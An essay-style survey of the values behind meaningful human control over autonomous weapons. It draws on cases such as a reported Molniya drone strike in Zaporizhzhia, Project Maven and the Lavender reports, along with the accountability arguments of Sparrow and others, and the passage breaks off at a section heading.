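# The values behind meaningful human control over weapons, and whose values they are

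## What meaningful human control means and how a value can underlie it

Meaningful human control is a requirement that many governments, campaigners and scholars want to place on weapons. People must keep enough knowledge of an attack, and enough influence over it, for the attack to count as their own decision under this requirement. How much is enough remains in dispute. The phrase entered the debate in 2013 in response to autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. States have discussed such weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty, and the talks were still going on in 2026. People who agree on the requirement may want it for different reasons, which affect how much control they would ask for and over what.

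### One attack in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a mass-produced fixed-wing drone, exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* summarize the New York Times investigation of the strike. The drone had no antenna through which an operator could have steered it. It had a camera and a minicomputer that sells for a few hundred dollars. The minicomputer was not encrypted, so Ukrainian experts could examine the terrain images the drone used to stay on course and the code that specified which kinds of object it would attack.

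On the investigators' account, people and software divided the work like this:

- Before the mission, developers trained the software to recognise certain classes of object, propane tanks among them.
- Before take-off, an operator programmed the drone to fly to one particular petrol station, and then launched it.
- In flight, the software compared the camera's view with the stored terrain images and held the course.
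- On the final approach, the software picked one object of a trained class as its aim point. Nobody could approve the choice or veto it.

The drone never reached that aim point. It failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The three deaths therefore came from a flying error, which can also happen with a remotely piloted drone. The case shows where human choice stopped, but it isn't evidence that the software chose its target badly.

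Nearly all the evidence comes from officials and experts on one side of the war. The reporters photographed the minicomputers in two other recovered drones, and Nvidia confirmed that it makes them, but Meduza points out that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. Autonomous drones had probably killed people before. According to Tom's Hardware, Ukraine's former defence minister told the New York Times that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a Ukrainian drone developer's claim that drones had full authority to select and kill in a test, but Kyiv has not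 confirmed this.

### What sets the weapon off, and what a person can control

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of armed conflict, defines autonomous weapons broadly. ICRC (2016) identifies two "critical functions", selecting a target (searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking it) and attacking it (any use of force against it). A weapon that does both without human intervention is autonomous, whether or not it contains artificial intelligence. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) therefore counts landmines, the close-in systems that shoot down incoming missiles, and some loitering munitions, which are drones that wait over an area until a target appears. It excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves and weapons that lock on to a target a person has already chosen.

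The Zaporizhzhia case is close to that last exclusion. Meduza notes that, until recently, armies used machine vision at scale only for locking on. In this case, a person picked a petrol station and software picked an object inside it. Someone who took the whole station to be the target could describe the software as an aiming device. The ICRC's definition seems to count against that reading, because the operator did not choose which object the drone would strike. Still, the case shows that "selecting a target" can happen in stages, with a person at one stage and a machine at the next.

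Every weapon of this kind needs a target profile, the set of sensor readings that triggers its attack. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons, set out the idea in *Target profiles* in August 2019. He observes that a gunner with an ordinary artillery piece applies force to a "where and when", choosing the place and moment the shell should land, while the user of an autonomous weapon applies force to a "what". The user supplies a description, and force lands wherever and whenever the sensors find a match. In the ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, the organisation's adviser Neil Davison says that the vehicle or the victim triggers the strike, not the user.

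A profile never matches the intended target exactly. A common anti-personnel mine goes off when something heavier than about 10 kg presses on a spring, a profile that fits soldiers, farmers and goats. An anti-vehicle mine with a threshold of 150 kg reacts to far fewer things, but a tractor will still set it off. A munition that reacts to engine heat does not distinguish a tank from a lorry full of vegetables. Narrowing the profile also means the weapon will miss some of the targets its user wants to hit. In Zaporizhzhia, the profile was the propane tank's appearance to a camera, so the city's defenders prop plastic sheeting at odd angles around the tanks to throw off the image recognition.

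People who ask for human control can mean control over different things, as *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), pointed out early in the debate. They may mean control over the weapon itself, which is largely a matter of design, testing and training. The people who built and launched the Molniya might claim to have had that kind of control. They may mean control over the critical functions, so that a person makes or approves each selection of a target, a standard the Molniya plainly fails to meet. Or they may mean control over the individual attack.

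In international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, an "attack" is an act of violence against the adversary. Article 36 accepts that one attack can include several strikes on several objects. A commander who knows a small area well, and knows that a group of enemy armoured vehicles is in it, might release a weapon that selects which vehicle to hit. The commander has given up control over one critical function but may still control the attack. At Zaporizhzhia, control over the attack depends on what the operator knew about the flats beside the petrol station and the people in and around them.

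Nobody has settled how much a single attack can include. If a commander can approve a week of strikes across a province as one attack, control over attacks means very little. Article 36 feared that autonomy would stretch the concept of an attack in this way. The ICRC proposes to treat each engagement of a specific person or object as a separate attack that begins when a human activates the weapon. The person who activates it would then have to judge in advance every strike that could follow.

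### Where the phrase comes from

The full phrase, "meaningful human control over individual attacks", dates from Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a commentary on British policy published in April of that year. The month before, a minister had promised the House of Lords that weapons would always be under human control. A 2011 defence ministry doctrine note, however, held that an unmanned aircraft could lawfully fire based on its own sensors, without consulting a person, provided its controlling system could be shown to assess the legal principles properly.

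The organisation Article 36 pointed out that a promise of "human control" without further detail excludes almost nothing, because somebody always sets some parameters of a mission, even for a fully autonomous weapon. It therefore added the word "meaningful". It asked for a positive obligation in international law to keep each individual attack under meaningful human control, and a ban on fully autonomous weapons would follow from that obligation. It named three minimum conditions: adequate information for the operator, a positive human action to start the attack, and accountability for the outcome. Some governments prefer other wording, such as the "appropriate levels of human judgment" in American policy.

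Three years later, in a paper for a CCW meeting in April 2016, Article 36 rested the requirement on two premises. People broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. And a person who presses a fire button because a computer prompts it, without any awareness of what is going on, does not exercise control in a substantive sense. The paper then listed four key elements:

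- Predictable, reliable and transparent technology. The weapon responds as its users expect, is not prone to failure, does no avoidable harm when it does fail, and works in a way that its practical users can understand.
- Accurate information for the user. Whoever plans or decides on the attack knows what it is meant to achieve, how the weapon works and what surroundings it will operate in, including what else fits the target profile and whether civilians are in the area.
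- Timely human judgement and action, and a potential for timely intervention. Someone decides to activate the weapon while the information is still good. If the weapon runs for a long time, someone may also need a way to stop it.
- Accountability to a certain standard. It covers the commander, and also the wider system that produces and maintains the weapon and supplies the information.

These elements come in degrees. In surroundings of equal complexity, a weapon that roams a larger area for a longer time is harder to predict, and its user controls it less. But a large stretch of open sea may be easier to understand than a small patch of land. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a companion paper by Roff and Moyes, gives the same four elements and spreads them over the time before, during and after the use of force. It also loosens one of them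 considerably by letting "timely" mean anything from picoseconds to days and letting another system intervene in place of a human.

In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) criticized a list stricter than Article 36's, which the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts, had put forward in 2014. It required full awareness of the target area and a means of calling off the attack rapidly. Horowitz and Scharre reply that people firing catapults had neither, and that a definition almost no weapon in history satisfies cannot explain what is new about autonomy. Article 36's version mostly escapes this objection because it requires less, but it has the drawback of leaving open how much of each element is sufficient. The objection also helps clarify the case of the Molniya. Nobody could call the drone back once it was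 in the air, but the same is true of a catapult stone, so the missing radio link cannot be the whole complaint. One difference is that the stone goes to a spot that a person aimed at.

### Held values, good values, and three ways they can support a requirement

An explanation of why anyone should want control will appeal to some value, and the word "value" has two senses. A value in the descriptive sense is something people consider important, and in the normative sense it is something they have good reason to consider important. Article 36's first premise, that people broadly consider an uncontrolled machine unacceptable, is descriptive. A survey could confirm or refute it, but a survey alone couldn't settle whether those people are right. Writers on autonomous weapons easily switch from one sense to the other, often within a paragraph.

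A value can stand behind the requirement in at least three ways.

Human control may have instrumental value, meaning that it produces some other good. For example, a commander about to release munitions that react to engine heat might see buses among the armoured vehicles and hold back, which would save lives. Article 36 argues more generally that when people assess an attack over a shorter time and a smaller area, they can estimate the danger to civilians more accurately and so protect them better. Because this is a claim about cause and effect, evidence can count against it. If tired or badly informed soldiers make more mistakes than software does, the same concern for civilians becomes a reason for less human control. Horowitz and Scharre describe a school of thought that fits this pattern. It holds that meaningful human control adds no new requirement and is simply a principle for designing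 and using weapons so that their use can comply with the laws of war.

Control may also be valuable in itself, in which case better sensors could not replace it. A soldier who could lawfully shoot an enemy but lets him go has spared him. A machine whose target profile happened to exclude that man would also leave him alive, but nobody would have spared him. Article 36 made an argument of this type in a footnote in 2013. The law of war draws its force from people who repeatedly choose to comply with it, and that choice has value only if they are free to do otherwise. Few people would want to field a machine that was free to commit war crimes. Critics can fairly ask how much this good matters when weighed against lives. Horowitz and Scharre raise the related question of what problem a further requirement would solve if an autonomous weapon could meet every existing rule of the law.

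Finally, control may be a convenient sign of the good. Suppose a treaty required every armed drone to carry a working radio link and to record an operator's approval of each strike. The drafters want careful judgement, which inspectors cannot observe, but inspectors can check for a radio link. The investigators in Zaporizhzhia reasoned similarly when they took the missing antenna as evidence that nobody had approved the final target. Such signs can mislead, however. Horowitz and Scharre imagine a person in a room who presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on, firing a weapon each time without exercising any judgement. Conversely, a pilot may think hard before firing a missile that no one can recall, and an inspector who looked only for a way to abort the strike would wrongly conclude that control was absent.

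One way to find out which of these someone has in mind is to ask whether they would still want human control if a machine spared more civilians than well-trained soldiers do. A person who wanted control only for the civilians' sake should be willing to give it up. Someone who still objects either has another value in mind or values control in itself. Someone who relied on control as a sign of care would look for a better sign. The same person can give all of these answers, each about a different value.

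The literature names several values that could underlie meaningful human control. Article 36 mentions the protection of civilians and the proper application of the law, the morality of how human beings treat one another, and the maintenance of peace and stability. Horowitz and Scharre list accountability, moral responsibility and controllability, which is a military's own interest in weapons that do what it intends. L'Osservatorio's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems*, a summary of a meeting on the ethics of human control, adds human agency and human dignity. One can also add the conscience of soldiers and the military advantages that control may lose or preserve.

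## Protecting lives and keeping attacks lawful

The most familiar reason for human control is that it should prevent wrongful deaths. When three campaigning organisations called for a treaty in November 2026, they listed unlawful killings and indiscriminate attacks first among the dangers of autonomous weapons (Human Rights Watch, 2026). On this view, control is valuable as a means of preventing such deaths, so the case for it depends on how well people and machines choose targets.

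### The argument from legal judgement

International humanitarian law places three duties on anyone who plans or carries out an attack. Distinction means aiming only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality means not attacking if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution means taking all feasible steps to spare civilians, such as checking the target again or calling off the attack when the facts change.

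The argument for human control goes as follows:

1. An attack must satisfy all three duties.
2. Satisfying them takes judgement about the particular situation, because no fixed list of sensor readings settles who is a civilian or how much harm is excessive.
3. Machines lack this judgement, or nobody can rely on them for it in war.
4. People have it, and can exercise it in the conditions under which they would supervise a weapon.
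5. So a person must judge.

The claims about what machines and people can do are empirical. Better engineering could make the claim about machines false. The claim about people often goes unstated, and it may already be false for a tired officer with a long list of targets.

In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini defend a version of this argument. They hold that engineers would have to solve many deep research problems before a weapon could match "a competent and conscientious human soldier" on distinction and proportionality. Until then, they argue, a human should serve as a fail-safe who stops unlawful attacks. By default, a person would choose each target, perhaps from options that a program suggests. Where planners have already mapped the targets, a person could approve the program's selection instead. For systems that shoot down missiles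 aimed at a ship or a base, the power to abort might be enough. They rule out any weapon that runs without human involvement after activation.

Distinction is hard for software because a person's legal status is not always visible. A farmer may carry a rifle, and a soldier who is trying to surrender still wears a uniform. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 American raid in Syria in which image-recognition software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. He says they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press, but the US military rejected his claim. Even if the software correctly detected a vehicle, someone still had to find out who was in it.

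A lawful attack can also kill someone who could have been spared. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, retells Paul Scharre's story from Afghanistan, where a little girl herding goats circled his sniper team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. The soldiers did not shoot her. A weapon programmed to kill combatants might have shot her, and that might have been legal. Someone who wants human control in order to save lives therefore has a reason to want it even over a weapon that always obeys the law.

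*Values, Proportionality, and Uncertainty in Military Autonomous Devices* (2024) explains that the proportionality test compares two values, anticipated military advantage and expected incidental harm, and that both are uncertain before an attack. Software might estimate how many people are in a building better than an officer could, but no common unit exists for comparing their lives with the military advantage of destroying a radar station. A commander could enter a limit on incidental harm in advance, but would then be making the judgement for many attacks at once, before knowing the circumstances of each.

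If lives are the only concern, it seems that testing could show a machine to be capable of judging when harm to civilians is excessive, though some people conclude that no amount of testing could. If software agreed with careful commanders on this as often as they agreed with one another, civilians would be about as safe with either, whether or not the software understood anything. There would still be an objection about who ought to decide, but it rests on values other than the protection of life.

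### Machines without fear or anger

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology whose research the US Army partly funded, disputes the assumption that people judge well in war. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he argued that machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot has no fear or anger and need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a target's identity is unclear. It could carry better sensors than human eyes and combine information from more sources. It could also record what the soldiers around it do, which might discourage crimes.

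Arkin adds that software need not share people's tendency to interpret new information to fit what they already expect. He cites the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 partly because its crew interpreted the evidence this way.

As evidence of soldiers' failings, Arkin relies heavily on a 2006 report from the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% reported mistreating noncombatants, by damaging property or by hitting or kicking someone unnecessarily. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines believed they owed noncombatants respect, and 17% thought all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat people as those with low levels, which supports Arkin's point about emotion quite directly. But the survey recorded attitudes and mostly lesser abuses.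 It did not measure how often soldiers attack the wrong person, which is the rate a machine would have to improve on.

Arkin is more cautious about machines than his critics sometimes suggest. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he says machines could outperform humans in narrow situations, "but not soon and not easily", and supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards. The unsolved problems he lists include telling combatants from civilians and recognising people who are out of the fight. If engineers solved them, he thinks there might be a moral duty to use the machines.

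So Arkin doesn't disagree much with Amoroso and Tamburrini about the machines of their day, but they use different benchmarks. Arkin compares a future machine with soldiers as they are, including angry and badly led ones, while Amoroso and Tamburrini compare present machines with a conscientious soldier. For someone concerned with saving lives, the right comparison is instead between the arrangements an army could actually field, to find which would wrongly kill the fewest people.

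One reply to Arkin is that a calm machine can still be unpredictable. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that tests designed to fool machine-learning systems have produced bizarre and potentially catastrophic mistakes that a human operator would easily notice and avoid. A good average score may hide such errors. In *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), the ICRC adds that the user of any autonomous weapon is to some degree uncertain when, where or why it will strike, and that machine learning increases this uncertainty.

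An enemy will also try to cause these errors, as the defenders of Zaporizhzhia did when they hung plastic sheeting around their propane tanks. In a subtler example from Devitt, a soldier in a tank is about to fire at a building when a normally reliable data feed shows civilians in front of it. The enemy has faked the feed, but by coincidence there really are civilians there. The soldier holds fire and is right only by luck, since the feed would have shown the same thing if the street had been empty. Devitt concludes that a weapon's beliefs must track the facts, so that they would change if the facts did. Testing a weapon without an opponent cannot establish that it meets this standard. People fall for forged feeds too, so deception counts against machines only where people are harder to deceive.

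Proportionality also limits Arkin's argument. Better sensors would improve the estimate of harm, and freedom from anger would remove one reason for discounting it, but neither determines how much harm is too much. Arkin's list of reasons why people kill civilians includes revenge and looting, which would not motivate a robot, but also strategic usefulness and the punishment of whole populations. The last two are often policies, and a robot that feels no hatred will still carry them out if its software permits it.

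### How targeting software has performed

The best-documented system is Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to find objects in drone footage and other imagery. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. In 2021, an experimental Air Force program was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence.

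These results support human control, but they are two and five years old, which is a long time in this field. They also measure whether software can identify an object, which is only the first step in a legal judgement.

Ukrainian companies have reached a similar view from experience. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the drone maker Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged. His company leaves the final strike to an operator to protect civilians, as does every other Ukrainian drone company that spoke to the outlet. Matviyuk expects software to do better in large offensives against uncamouflaged targets.

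Results in the field are harder to interpret. Airwars, an organisation that records civilian harm, compared alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarizes the figures from The Intercept, which published the analysis with Airwars. Strikes rose from 64 to 153 and the minimum number of civilians killed from 25 to 79, or from about 0.4 to 0.5 deaths per strike.

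Maven may have had nothing to do with the rise. Shortly before it arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which changed the rules for strikes there. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Shabibi concludes only that he finds no evidence for advocates' claim that the software reduces harm.

The deadliest recent case mainly involved human error. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, an American missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. The Maven Smart System, a targeting platform Palantir built for the Pentagon, had generated hundreds of strike coordinates that day, and many critics suspected the software.

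Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports instead that people had put the compound on a target list using outdated intelligence. His sources are former officials and unnamed people familiar with the campaign. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, relaying a later Los Angeles Times report, adds that an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool with no link to the official target database. People reviewed the building several times after that, but nobody updated the entry.

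If this account is right, Minab is evidence against the assumption that human review protects civilians. Albergotti suggests that software might have caught the error, since the school appeared in Iranian business listings. More automation could be used to stop attacks, with a program comparing every target with public maps and flagging mismatches for a person to examine.

But software also adds to the number of targets that people must check. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), Palantir's chief technology officer claims that planning for about 1,000 targets in the second Gulf War took 50 to 100 people six months, and that one person has now planned for twice as many in two weeks. He has a commercial interest in this claim, but if he is right, a person working ten hours a day without a day off would have about four minutes for each target.

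### Twenty seconds per target

People who supervise machines tend to trust them too much, which is known as automation bias. They may accept a wrong output or stop looking for what the machine has missed. Human Rights Watch (2024) attributes the bias partly to a belief that digital tools are more neutral than people. It reports that studies, some on military uses, have found that people scrutinise automated outputs less and may keep relying on them even when other information contradicts them. It does not say how large the effect is, which matters a great deal for the value of human control. The bias should be worse under time pressure, when many targets are demanded, or when a program displays 90% confidence but is right a quarter of the time.

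Disturbing reports of perfunctory review have come from Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published the testimony of six Israeli intelligence officers about a program called Lavender. According to his +972 Magazine article, *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Lavender rated more than two million people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and the army treated anyone above a chosen threshold as a target.

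Longreads (2024) quotes the original report's claim that officers normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, only to check that the target was male. They knew that the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases. According to Ynetnews, that figure apparently comes from the intelligence unit's own random sampling, after which the army approved the system's extensive use. Magzter's *'The Machine Did It Coldly'*, which reproduces a Guardian article, quotes an officer who handled dozens of targets a day and claimed to have had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

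The Israeli military denies this account. It told the Guardian that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one, and described the supposed system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It said its directives require analysts to verify each target independently, and its procedures require an individual assessment of the military advantage and civilian harm expected from each strike.

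The military describes its rules and the officers describe what they did, so both could be partly right. The officers are anonymous, and outsiders cannot inspect the system. But Human Rights Watch has evidence about the nature of the tool that is hard to reconcile with the denial. In February 2023 the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, the Israeli signals intelligence unit, gave a presentation on a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or something built on the same technology.

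Lavender was a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon. As Human Rights Watch explains, it supplied information, and a person separately decided on each attack and carried it out. Formally, this is more control than anyone had over the final target of the Molniya in Zaporizhzhia. The reports matter to the debate on autonomous weapons because many proposals would likewise require a person to approve each target.

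It isn't clear that the officers had automation bias. By their own account they knew the error rate, the army did not require a thorough check, and their superiors kept demanding more targets. Training people to distrust computers would do little to change any of this. Abraham also reports that the army allowed up to 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a suspected junior militant. If so, a version of Lavender that never misidentified anyone would still have contributed to killing many civilians, under a limit that people had set.

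### An invented example

Suppose that software nominates 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. (The numbers are invented, although the error rate matches the one reported for Lavender.) With no review, the army carries out 100 wrongful strikes. A careful reviewer who catches 80% of the errors reduces that to 20, while a hurried reviewer who catches 10% reduces it only to 90. Both reviews would satisfy a treaty that required only a person's approval.

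Reviewers also reject valid targets. If the careful reviewer rejects 15% of the 900 valid targets and the hurried one rejects 1%, they reject 135 and 9 respectively. Rejecting a valid target does not wrong civilians, but the enemy fighters who are spared may go on to kill people. A commander who sees 135 valid targets rejected will also be tempted to tell the reviewer to be less strict.

Now compare analysts who work without software and err more often, so that 20% of their nominations are wrong. Nobody reviews their work.

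| Arrangement | Strikes on valid targets | Wrongful strikes | Wrongful share of strikes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software alone | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Software and careful reviewer | 765 | 20 | 2.5% |
| Software and hurried reviewer | 891 | 90 | 9.2% |
| Unaided analysts, 1,000 nominations | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| Unaided analysts, 100 nominations | 80 | 20 | 20% |

For the same number of nominations, software with even a hurried reviewer causes less than half as much wrongful damage as the unaided analysts, which illustrates Arkin's argument. But the analysts would probably not produce 1,000 nominations in the same time. Human Rights Watch reports that Israeli officers have said publicly that their tools generate as many targets in days as previously took a year. If the analysts produce only 100 nominations, they cause 20 wrongful strikes, compared with 90 from the software and its reviewer.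 An army can therefore kill more people by mistake even when it truthfully claims that software has made each strike more accurate.

The careful reviewer is also slow. One person can review 1,000 targets in about five and a half hours at 20 seconds each, but needs 1,000 hours, or 25 working weeks, at an hour each. An army that wants the careful reviewer's results has to hire many more reviewers or strike fewer targets.

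### When control could cost lives

Even a bad reviewer never adds a wrongful strike to the list if they can only reject targets. But human control could still harm civilians indirectly if commanders accepted a worse list, or a faster pace, because they trusted the reviewer to catch the mistakes. The hurried reviewer in the example would miss nine in ten of those mistakes.

Human control could also do harm when people do more than reject attacks. An officer might overrule software that had correctly withheld an attack, or choose targets by hand when a program would choose better. Devitt imagines a child who walks into a building after someone has fired a missile at it. If the missile could recognise the child and abort by itself, it would save the child's life, but a rule against machine decisions might prevent this.

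Concern for lives therefore supports giving people and machines different powers at different stages. At present, it is a good reason to let a person refuse any target, if they have the time and information to find errors and are free to act on them. It is an equally good reason to let software block a human decision, as comparing the target with public maps might have done at Minab. It is no reason to keep a reviewer who catches almost no errors, except perhaps as a starting point for better review.

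To find out whether human control works, armies would have to plant known errors among the target nominations and count how many the reviewers catch. The trials would have to run at the pace of a real campaign, with an opponent trying to deceive both the reviewers and the software. If such trials showed that software made fewer wrongful strikes alone than with people choosing targets or overruling it, concern for lives would be a reason against human control. The case for human control would then depend on other reasons, such as that someone must be accountable for errors, or that killing by machine wrongs its victims even when it is accurate.

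## Keeping someone responsible

People want somebody to answer for a wrongful killing, and a court cannot try a drone. For this reason, someone could insist on human control even if they expected software to make fewer mistakes than soldiers. People who make this argument fear a responsibility gap, in which a weapon causes serious wrongful harm but it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible.

### Blame, liability and explanation

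A person is morally responsible for a death if it would be fair to blame them for it. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) lists the usual conditions: the person decided freely, knew the circumstances, and could act as they intended. The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) distinguishes moral responsibility from merely causing a death, which a volcano can also do.

Legal liability is the responsibility a court can impose. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that criminal responsibility typically requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, whereas strict liability requires little more than having caused the harm. A government could therefore owe compensation for a death even if no one is criminally responsible for it.

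There is also a duty to explain a death to the relatives. Robert Sparrow writes in *Killer Robots* (2007) that they are entitled to know who was responsible and what their reasons were. The explanation may not include a culprit. The deaths at Minab reportedly resulted from an outdated database entry, and the families had a claim to know that whether or not anyone committed a crime.

Blaming someone acknowledges that victims' families were wronged, not just unlucky. Compensation helps support them, and an explanation lets them stop guessing what happened. Soldiers need blame to be fair, since they are the most likely to stand trial. Citizens need to know who set a policy before they can vote that person out.

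### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine had a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks whom to charge here. His argument runs roughly as follows:

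1. It is a condition of fighting a just war that someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it.
2. If a highly autonomous weapon kills unjustly, the candidates are its programmers, the commander who sent it and the machine.
3. The programmers are not responsible, because they could neither predict nor control what it chose.
4. The commander is not responsible either, because the commander's orders did not determine what it chose.
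5. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish it.
6. So nobody can fairly answer for the deaths, and using such weapons is wrong.

Sparrow defends the opening premise by arguing that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and that wars would be much worse if nobody could prosecute war crimes. He accepts that accidents sometimes leave nobody to blame, but objects to weapons that make this typical.

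Sparrow's argument concerns machines that form and revise their own aims. He compares the autonomous weapons of 2007 to artillery, whose shells may also land in the wrong place. The Molniya that crashed in Zaporizhzhia seems closer to those weapons than to his imagined aircraft. Sparrow thinks requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but that armies would face pressure to drop the requirement because people react slowly and enemies can jam radio links. A version of the problem also arises when a person has the final say. A fighter pilot with no time to check may decide to fire because a computer has marked an aircraft as hostile.

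### Are all three really excluded?

Sparrow accepts that negligent programmers are responsible. He excuses other programmers partly because they may have warned the army about the weapon's limits, and partly because a machine that learns may act on its experience more than on its original program. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. But engineers, unlike parents, design their creation to kill and sell it to an army. If they release a weapon that will keep changing in ways they cannot predict, they are arguably already negligent. They could also prevent it from learning during a mission, which Miller suggests may keep unpredictability low. Engineers have the best excuse when they tested a stable weapon carefully and still missed something.

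Armies prefer to hold the commander responsible, as they do for artillery. Sparrow finds this odd, because armies buy smart weapons believing they are more reliable than shells. If the machine really selects its own targets, he argues, the commander risks punishment for decisions that someone or something else made. Miller replies that leaders who use a weapon they know, or should know, is unpredictable are morally responsible for the unjust harm that follows. Schieman, in a preprint on Sparrow's argument, also grants that people who let robots loose obviously bear some responsibility for what the robots do.

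Miller's reply is convincing when a commander was reckless, but less so when the weapon had a long, good record and the commander took every reasonable precaution. Such a commander is responsible for using the weapon, but the decision was reasonable, so a murder conviction would be unjust. A human pilot with an equally good record might also commit an atrocity that no commander could foresee, but a court could then try the pilot. Sparrow's responsibility gap is therefore real, though narrower than he suggests.

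An army could lock up or dismantle the machine, but Sparrow counts this as punishment only if the machine suffers in a way that would move us to sympathy and give us reason to apologise if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person. Losing it in battle would be as bad as losing a soldier, which would defeat the purpose of sending it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. Responsibility may not depend so closely on punishment, however. Miller instead excludes machines because they cannot recognise moral reasons or form intentions. Either argument is enough to rule out holding a drone that runs an image classifier responsible.

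Sparrow compares his imagined machines with child soldiers to help show that something can make its own decisions without understanding them well enough to be fully responsible. The comparison also suggests a reply to Sparrow, because when a child soldier kills someone, we usually blame the adults who armed the child. International law treats recruiting young children to fight as a war crime in itself. A treaty could similarly make it an offence to deploy a weapon that nobody adequately understands, whatever the weapon goes on to do. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a later article in the same journal as Sparrow's, goes further and argues that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle.

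The premise that someone must always be responsible is also open to doubt. Suppose soldiers on a mission would wrongfully kill ten people, and someone would be responsible for each death, while machines would wrongfully kill only two, but no one would be responsible. Sparrow's premise favours sending the soldiers, which would be hard to justify to the eight additional victims. He could reply that an army never tried for what its machines do would become careless with them, and the machines would then kill more people. That is plausible, but he gives no evidence for it. It seems more reasonable to treat responsibility as an important good that saving enough lives could outweigh.

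### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, want engineers and armies to design weapons, and the institutions around them, so that the gap does not arise. They begin with John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of ordinary responsibility, on which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic person may see an injured stranger in the street and be unable to go out and help, so the process does not respond to reasons well enough. A brainwashed person's behaviour may respond to reasons, but the reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory to processes that include machines, and arrive at two conditions for meaningful human control.

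The tracking condition requires the system, which includes the people as well as the weapon, to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Being right by luck does not count as tracking, as with the soldier who held fire because of a forged data feed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies perfectly but was detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves in its training pictures.

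The tracing condition requires that the system's behaviour be traceable to at least one person who helped to design or use it. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may justifiably blame them for those effects. They need not be at the controls when the harm happens. A drunk driver may be incapable of steering by the time of the crash, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink before driving.

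Neither condition requires someone to approve each shot. A commander who plans an attack properly and then releases a weapon could satisfy both. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that existing military procedures would ensure this. They cite former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon's list of what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. It includes the weapon's accuracy, whether it can comply with the law in that place, whether anyone can deactivate it immediately, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained. A general may not know all this even if a regulation requires it.

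### A strike on a trailer

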